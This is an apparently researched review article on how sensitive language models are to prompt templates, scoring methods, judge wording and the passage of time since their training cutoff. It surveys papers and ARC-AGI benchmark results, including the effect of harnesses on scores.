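Take the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, and some invented scores. With both words hidden the score is −2. Showing only "green" raises it to −1.5, and showing only "hand" raises it to −1.8, so the words contribute 0.5 and 0.2 on their own. With both words visible the score is 1. The separate contributions only account for a rise from −2 to −1.3, so the remaining 2.3 belongs to the pair. Qin and colleagues call such a contribution an interaction. For any group of words S, the formula is

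I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′),

where the sum runs over every smaller group S′ inside S, including the empty group and S itself, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible.

Adding up all the interactions gives back the original score exactly, but the same algebra would work for any function of the visible words. Empirically, the largest 3% to 5% of interactions are enough to reproduce the model's score closely. The method takes a lot of computation, because a question of nine words with four one-word options has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations of hidden and visible words. For longer texts, Qin and colleagues merge words into phrases or always leave the less informative words visible.

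One example asks which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched one model's choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which links the right option to the point of the question, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

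Their sensitivity metric, IPS, compares each important interaction across two templates. If its effect is a under one template and b under the other, its change is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2),

and IPS is the average over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It runs from 0 to 2. The "lay eggs" interaction changes by only about 0.03, while the four-word interaction gets the maximum of 2. Any interaction that changes sign gets a 2, however small its effect, so the metric can't tell a serious reversal from a minor one.

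### What lowered sensitivity in the 50 models

Qin and colleagues ran the models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, using five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- **Size.** Within a model series, sensitivity fell steadily as the number of parameters grew.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Almost all the instruction-trained models were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
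- **Dense architecture.** A dense model uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of them, which saves computation, and these models were more sensitive even when the number of active parameters was similar. Qin and colleagues suspect that a small change in the template can send the same question to different parts of the network.
- **Worked examples.** Adding a single example to the prompt usually produced the largest improvement, and further examples helped less.

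The same pattern held on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased prompts or reordered instructions. This is fairly good evidence that scale and instruction training help, especially because the comparisons were within families of related models. It also complicates the argument, because many of the largest recent models use the mixture-of-experts design.

The improvement was uneven, though. Qin and colleagues sorted the interactions by the share of the input's words they involve. Interactions among few words were already the most stable, and all four factors mainly made these more stable. Interactions among many words were the least stable and barely improved. By this measure, a bigger model may be nearly as unstable as a smaller one when the right answer depends on combining many details.

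The absolute IPS scores are also high, ranging from 1.27 for the least sensitive model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 1.75 for the most sensitive, Mistral-7B-v0.3. A model would score 1.27 if every important interaction kept its sign but grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. But users see only the answer, and in the examples that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models with lower IPS did give more consistent answers, so the metric is relevant to users, but it probably overstates the problem for them. Accuracy-based tests of newer models, such as Brittlebench, give more direct evidence of how much users are affected.

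Earlier results were mixed. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023), which tested LLaMA models on questions about time with three prompt templates, reported more variation with worked examples than without. Chat training had no consistent effect. A chat model varied least on one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points across templates, and a chat model varied most on another, with 7.63 points. These templates differed from one another more than Qin's did, since one rewrote the prompt as natural prose and another left out the instruction.

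### Puzzles that no model had seen

The main evidence about reasoning comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to the ARC-Challenge science questions). In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are newly invented, unlike the reworked school arithmetic in tests such as GSM-Symbolic. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on private puzzles from the first version. The foundation announces record scores only on puzzles it keeps off the public web, to reduce the risk that a model has memorized them.

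OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* gives the average human tester's score as 60%.

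ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. At each turn, the model gets a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colors and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to experiment to find out what the game is. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

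The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores that spring, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
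| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 100% |

A harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, manages its context and runs its tools. ARC Prize's results page gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the higher of the two scores, so the November results probably come from a similar setup. The safest comparison is therefore between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, both on ARC Prize's Standard harness and less than two months apart.

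*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize foundation, also reports that Astra, on the more favorable harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but they did not on this test.

Progress was very fast, but it started near zero each time. A model that scored 75.7% on the first set of puzzles got 3.0% on the second, and one that scored 92.5% on the second got 7.8% on the third. A change of format should not have lowered scores so much if reasoning let models handle whatever they had not seen. Still, developers now seem able to close such a gap within months of a test's release.

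The gains are also mostly limited to the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while the smaller Haiku 5.5, tested nine days later, scored 2.8%. This gap fits the claim that scale matters, though the two models may also differ in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its October version but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A company that uses a cheaper model in its product gets little of this adaptability.

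### Training on similar puzzles

Keeping the puzzles private stops developers from training on them, but developers can still build and train on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so this remains a suspicion.

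Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, provides some independent evidence of training on genre-specific data. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5, although it had clearly beaten Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3 (30% against about 20%). It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits such training, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

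Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole. Some of the gain was probably general, though ARC-AGI-3 probably overstated it.

Defenders of the data argument may not see this as an objection, because they expect progress to come from making unfamiliar inputs familiar. Ning himself expects that as researchers add more edge cases, models will learn to handle a wider range of abstract problems, as happened with coding benchmarks. The 2021 list also recommended unusual and simulated data. But the method requires someone to think of the format in advance. Its results show how well a developer can prepare a model for a known kind of unfamiliar input, and are much weaker evidence about kinds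 that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the harnesses let it carry different amounts of information from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

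| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

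OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth of the output tokens. Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

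Most of this probably isn't cheating, though it could look like it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The two settings that OpenAI turned on are general ones of this kind. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, seems closer to what he rules out. It makes a model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached 99% on the public games, though ARC Prize has not verified the result. The researchers also used a stronger model or setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

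These results weaken, in one respect, the claim that models have become robust. According to Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so the Standard harness, which discards it, puts them in conditions unlike their training. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 36 points lower on the same games with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. Because the Standard harness also removes information, this drop isn't strictly prompt sensitivity, and a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would play badly too. ARC Prize nonetheless thinks that a future general intelligence should cope with those conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems a fairer measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. Both scores matter to anyone planning to build the model into their own software.

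### Robots, a new card game and ordinary work

ARC-AGI-3 is still a narrow test, since ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Robot control is closer to that complexity. On RoboDojo, which tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. That is impressive for a general model, but a model "never explicitly trained" on a task may still have had similar examples in its training data, and only Anthropic can check.

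OpenAI cites a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorized the game, but it had presumably read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*, so the result is as much evidence for the value of broad training data as for the model's reasoning.

After GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, some users complained that in long tasks it stopped to ask odd questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret, and repeated steps in loops. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays these complaints from another news site. They are weak evidence, because nobody counted how often the failures occurred or showed that unfamiliar input caused them. The model also scored 53 on a coding index, the same as GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI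 employee attributed part of the gap between early reviews and public reactions to changes the company made in the days before release, after some testers had already tried the model. He said the company ran no new tests in that interval.

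## The case that much of the fragility comes from scoring and vague prompts

According to the argument from scale, the models of 2023 were fragile, but developers have since fixed most of the problem. Other researchers doubt that the models were ever that fragile. They think many experiments marked correct answers wrong because the answers came in an unexpected form, or gave the model too little instruction to tell what the task was. Either fault would make accuracy vary with the prompt, even if the model understood every version equally well. If they are right, a developer whose model seems to fail under some prompt layouts should check the scoring and the instructions before paying for a larger model.

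### Correct answers in the wrong form

Researchers mark thousands of answers at a time, so they usually rely on simple software. One common method is to search the model's reply for the answer. A program that looks for "(B)" will mark "I'd go with the second option" wrong. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual program counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

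Log-likelihood scoring, the method behind the main FormatSpread results, selects the permitted answer with the highest probability without having the model write a reply. The model may have been about to write something else. One template in *Flaw or Artifact?* tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that followed this instruction would begin with "I". If the scoring software checks only the letters A to D in that position, it compares four probabilities close to zero, and their order may not match the option the model would have named at the end of its sentence.

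Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, measured how small these probabilities get. One of their tasks was to sort news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. With "minimal" prompts, which had no instruction and followed the style of the original GPT-3 paper, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the four labels a combined probability of less than 0.1%, compared with about 32% when the prompts stated the task and listed the labels.

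In Pecher and colleagues' results, the model did worse when the labels had very low probabilities, but its preferences among them still carried a lot of information. On the minimal prompts that gave the labels the lowest probabilities, it sorted 66% of the stories correctly, compared with 75% on the other minimal prompts and 25% for guessing. Their suggestion that choices made at such low probabilities are more or less random is therefore too strong.

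### What changed when a language model did the marking

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All date from 2024 or early 2025. The templates differed in their instructions, in whether the options were lettered or numbered, and in the reply format.

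The researchers then marked the answers in two ways, with the usual software and with a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, so it only had to decide whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The model apparently knew the answers all along, and some templates hid this from the software. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but that must be a mistake. Twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, and one of 0.5 allows a range of about 2.5.)

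Rankings also became steadier across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With four models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark (four open models) | Log-likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
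|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The result on GPQA Diamond is much less reassuring than the one on ARC-Challenge. The average rank correlation is 0.50, lower than the 0.6 that would result from swapping the top two models and also the bottom two. The four models may have scored close together on such hard questions, so that tiny changes would reorder them. Including the three commercial models raises the average to 0.90, but probably because they are much stronger than the open ones and keep their places under any prompt.

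Good marking software did as well as a judge on MATH, a set of competition problems. The software simplifies each expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one. Rank agreement was 0.96 with either method.

Hua and colleagues also tested two models from 2023. Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 37% under the usual scoring and 56% with the judge, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8. For Mistral-7B the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. They conclude that newer models did not fix the variability, because most of it never came from the models. This is probably their most important result, since much of the early evidence for fragility comes from the Llama-2 family. But it covers only two models, and the multiple-choice templates contained no worked examples, so it can't explain the failures that Su and colleagues caused by changing the character that separates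 examples.

Whether an answer in the wrong form is a real failure also depends on who or what reads it. A person will understand "I'd go with the second option". But suppose a company sorts customer emails with software that expects one word, such as "refund". If the model instead writes "This looks like a request for money back", the email goes to the wrong place even though the model understood it.

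### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three undergraduates mark replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Each benchmark's replies came from a single model, so the check covers only Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini. The students' majority marks agreed closely with the judge's on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed with one another more often.

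The same marks show how often a question got the same result, right or wrong, under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

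Whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions. Random word choice can't be the reason, because Hua and colleagues had each model always pick its most probable next word. They take these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but that is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond.

Accuracy can stay steady across templates even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets the same result on 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions whatever the template, and on the other 100 each new template is like a coin toss. The number it gets right among those 100 will have a standard deviation of 5, so its overall accuracy will have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues found the same standard deviation for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. The template could therefore be deciding one answer in ten, and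 in the human-marked sample 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions changed result at least once.

The table uses a strict measure, however. A question counts as unstable if just one of its twelve results differs from the rest, so 52% does not mean that half the answers change every time. With only 50 questions, the true figure for GPQA Diamond could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Some templates also changed more than the layout. The MATH templates had different worked examples, and some NarrativeQA templates imitated a game show or a crime novel.

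For the same model, far more answers changed on graduate-level questions than on school ones. This fits the idea that a layout adds a small push towards some answers, which only matters when the model is nearly undecided. Wording may therefore matter most on the questions where people most need help. The flips mostly cancel out in average accuracy, so someone choosing between two models can reasonably rely on it, but someone who asks a single hard question might have got a different answer with different phrasing. The paper doesn't report worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right under every template, which would have shown this sensitivity on individual questions.

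### Prompts that leave out the task

Pecher and colleagues made a related criticism, that many studies of prompt sensitivity use vague prompts. These prompts give the model a text and a label such as "Sentiment:", without saying what to do or which answers are allowed. The model has to infer the task, and it may infer a different one from each version of the prompt.

To test this, they wrote or collected ten minimal prompts and ten with clear instructions for each of three classification tasks: the news stories, film reviews (positive or negative) and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They ran three LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-trained versions. On MMLU, the clear prompts almost eliminated the variation between prompts for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives its average accuracy under log-likelihood scoring, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts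 in brackets.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU | Minimal prompts | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Instruction-trained | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Instruction-trained, with worked examples | 66.7% (2.4) | 69.4% (0.2) |

The worked examples (two for each possible answer) helped nearly as much as the instructions, presumably because they also show the model what the task is. Pecher and colleagues conclude that examples combined with instruction training remove most of the problem.

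Clear instructions did not always help. On the news stories, all three base models scored lower with them than with minimal prompts. LLaMA-2-13B, for instance, fell from 60.5% to 49.4%. On the film reviews, the instructions lowered LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled its standard deviation, from 5.1 to 11.9 points.

The news task results with worked examples are also odd. With examples added to minimal prompts, the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 89.2%. With clear instructions, it scored 70.43% without examples and 70.35% with them. Eight examples would normally make a bigger difference, so the model may not have received them in those runs. If so, the study understates the combined effect of instructions and examples.

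Another test by Pecher and colleagues fits the 2021 concern better than the theory of vague prompts. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and the researchers ran some prompts with these markers and some without. When the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B had to write out its answers to MMLU questions from minimal prompts, adding the markers raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 68.6% and cut the standard deviation from 16.5 points to 1.8. The prompts were as vague as before but looked more like the model's training data. The markers helped much less on the film reviews, where average accuracy rose from 14% to 26% and the variation grew.

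Pecher and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a prompt, to test whether it could recover the correct label. It did well in the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, but its accuracy dropped steadily over the last few layers. They infer that the models can solve the task but fail when turning the solution into output. This is plausible, but the classifier was trained on the correct labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model was using the information it found.

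The study covers only small models from one family, and the instruction-trained versions may have seen these public datasets in training. Vague prompts also can't account for all the earlier results. Pecher and colleagues count the FormatSpread paper among the studies that gave no instructions, but its prompts contained an instruction and at least one worked example. Their argument is stronger for prompts that don't state the task. Such a prompt may have no single right answer, and a model that interprets it differently each time isn't failing the way a self-driving car fails when it misses a tilted stop sign.

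### How steady the judges are

If a language model does the marking, its own sensitivity to prompts becomes part of the measurement. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make this point in *JudgeSense*, in direct reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*. They had 25 models judge 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also ran each instruction twice, because a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt. They measured the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement with itself on the same prompt minus its agreement across the two wordings.

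| What the judge had to decide | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, reduced to high (4–5) or low (1–3) | 7.4 points |
| Whether a statement is correct, yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Judges that gave ratings were much less consistent than judges that chose between two answers, mostly because they had more grades to choose from. Most of the ratings that disagreed differed by only one point. Even so, rewording changed some yes-or-no verdicts. On factual statements, one Gemini Flash model lost 10 points of agreement, while a newer one lost 1.6. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was also a Gemini Flash model.

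The clearest evidence about numerical ratings comes from *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), which tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales that differed in length and in whether they included decimals or negative numbers. The researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 1 and divided that range into three equal categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score up or down by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of the texts in a different category.

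Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. Much of this came from scales with negative numbers. On a scale from 0 to 10, a harmless comment gets a 0, the lowest score. The models still tended to give it a 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 is the midpoint and counts as moderately toxic. A detailed rubric didn't make the scores steadier, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

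These tasks have no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't directly test the kind of marking that Hua and colleagues used. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The judges were consistent on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less consistent when rating the quality of chatbot replies and summaries.

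A right-or-wrong verdict should also be less sensitive to wording for a mathematical reason. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass-or-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and a new wording moves a reply's hidden score from 0.9 to 0.7, a rating would change, but the verdict would still be a pass. Only replies with scores near the cutoff are at risk of a changed verdict. When a judge compares "Option C" with the reference answer "C", the hidden score is presumably close to 1 and far from any cutoff. Deciding whether a loose paraphrase captures the point of a story is harder, which may be why NarrativeQA had the weakest agreement between the judge and the students. However, verdicts also hide real differences in quality, and Cole recommends at least three grades when developers use verdicts to train a model.

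A judge with only two choices can still be unreliable if the choices are close. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two responses was better, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that asking a model to choose between good answers is a riskier measure than checking answers against a known one.

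None of this undermines the central finding of *Flaw or Artifact?* for multiple-choice questions. An erratic judge would normally make scores vary more between templates, so it can't explain why they varied so little, and the students' marks agreed with most of the judge's verdicts. The problem is more serious for studies that rely on a judge's preferences, such as Cao and colleagues' comparison of the best and worst wordings of a request, because an unstable judge may have made the tested models look more fragile than they were.

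## The case that time is a different kind of shift

Nobody can train a model on reports of an event that hasn't happened yet. Better marking doesn't change that, and neither does scale, because a hundred times as much text from before the training cutoff would still contain no account of later events. On this view, temporal drift differs in kind from prompt sensitivity. A model that gets a question right after "Answer:" and wrong after "ANSWER:" evidently has the knowledge it needs, but it has no knowledge of an election held last week.

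Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) write in *Temporal Generalization* that "the future can be arbitrarily different" unless researchers have later data or can assume something about how the world changes. To look for a way around this, they trained small language models on news text one month at a time, saved a copy each month, and tried to construct future models from the saved copies. One method averaged the copies, and another assumed that the parameters would keep moving in the direction they had moved last month. No method consistently beat the latest copy. When the researchers used later data to find the ideal step for the second method, it was often smaller than last month's movement and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

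The claim is right in principle, but it leaves open how different the future usually is. Most of next month's text will be about people, places and ideas that already exist. How much scale helps with temporal drift therefore depends on what has changed.

### New facts, changed answers and a changing mix

The simplest case is a new fact, such as the outbreak of a war after the cutoff. No earlier text reports it, though a model trained on relevant text may predict something similar.

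In other cases the question is old but its answer has changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give a formal definition. If a(f, t) is the right answer to question f at time t, the fact has drifted for a given model when

a(f, cutoff) ≠ a(f, now).

The researchers collected 3,511 questions about who governs a place, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, with exact dates for every change. They separated wrong answers into stale recall, where the model names somebody who once held the post, and confabulation, where it names somebody who never did. Llama-2-7B-chat, whose training data ended in September 2022, made both kinds of error. Its stale answers included Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Josh Shapiro) and Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club PSG in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique). For the Croatian club NK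 Lokomotiva, it confabulated, naming a man who had never coached the club.

The first two examples are hard to explain by missing information alone. Wolf had reached his term limit, and the election to replace him was two months away when the model's training data ended. Tuchel had left PSG at the end of 2020. A model that made full use of its training text would have known that Tuchel had left and that Wolf would soon leave office.

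One likely reason for such mistakes is that the training text contains many answers to the same question, each true at a different time. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) gives the example of the US president, who in the training data may be George Washington, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes earlier work that found the same problem in medicine. Eight leading models did much worse on questions whose accepted answer had changed, often giving the old answer because older literature dominated their training data. A larger or better-trained model might learn to sort old answers from current ones, but it still couldn't know who won an election held after its cutoff.

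Stale answers are also hard to detect. Elbadry and colleagues tested six open models and found that uncertainty measures and similar checks performed close to chance at separating changed facts from unchanged ones (0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.83 to 0.95. Since a model's training can't reflect later changes, the classifier probably detects something correlated with change, such as how long someone had already held a post.

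The mix of topics and language also changes over time, even where no particular fact is at issue. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by training models only on Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period, so it assigned each byte of the later words roughly one-ninth the probability. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. This is an ordinary covariate shift, and broader training data plausibly help with it as they do with unusual prompts.

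These changes differ from a provider altering its model. A company can update the model behind a chatbot without renaming it, and the answers to old questions may then change even though the world has not. Asking a service the same questions in January and in June shows the effect of the provider's changes. To measure temporal drift, a researcher has to keep one model fixed and ask it about events from both months. This is easiest with open models, because the provider cannot alter a downloaded copy.

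### The 2021 experiment

*Mind the Gap* (2021) is the standard source for the claim that models perform worse on text written after their training cutoff. Its results are dated because its models were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, but its design is still good.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained the same 287-million-parameter model twice, on equal amounts of text. The "time-stratified" copy was trained on nothing published after September 2017. The control copy's training text ran through 2018 and 2019 but excluded the test articles. Both copies then predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, 1,000 from each month. Some months' documents are harder for any model, so it matters that the two copies are compared on the same month.

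The metric was perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Control | Training ended in September 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The often-quoted 16% depends on how much recent text the control was trained on, so it isn't a rate at which models become outdated. About 35% of the control's CustomNews training text came from the test period, compared with 6% for WMT, and Lazaridou and colleagues give this as the reason for the larger gap on CustomNews.

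The gap between the copies widened from month to month on all three collections. It also appeared with earlier test years and in German. When the researchers moved the end of training back in six-month steps, as far as September 2012, the loss kept growing.

The model's predictions deteriorated fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The researchers also identified 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern" (New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017). The stale model's perplexity on these words was about 110, against 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time a new word appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the model's memory, because the model could then copy it.

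Two question-answering tests fit the same pattern. In one, models had to name the holders of various government offices in 2019 without any text to consult, and those whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate. In the other, models answered questions about a 2009 news article they were given, and a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained on data up to the end of 2009. Drift therefore lowers accuracy most when a model has to answer from memory, which is the reason for giving it search tools.

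### What larger models changed

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a stale model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the first. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but the rate at which it fell behind was not significantly different. By late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed the larger, stale one.

The larger model performed better throughout the period, but its performance declined over time at a rate not significantly different from the smaller model's. Its 5.5% gain would offset most of the average loss on WMT and about a third of the loss on CustomNews. Kocur cites the experiment as showing that scale alone does not fix the problem, but the model was only 60% larger, and the decline might still slow with a thousandfold increase in size.

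Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, covered a wider range, again with models that are now old. They pretrained models on web text from different years, fine-tuned them on five tasks whose examples had known dates, and found that performance was worse whether the test data were older or newer than the pretraining data. Fine-tuning did not remove this loss, which was larger for a model of 1.5 billion parameters than for one of 20 million. A very small model learns few facts about any year, so it has little that can go out of date.

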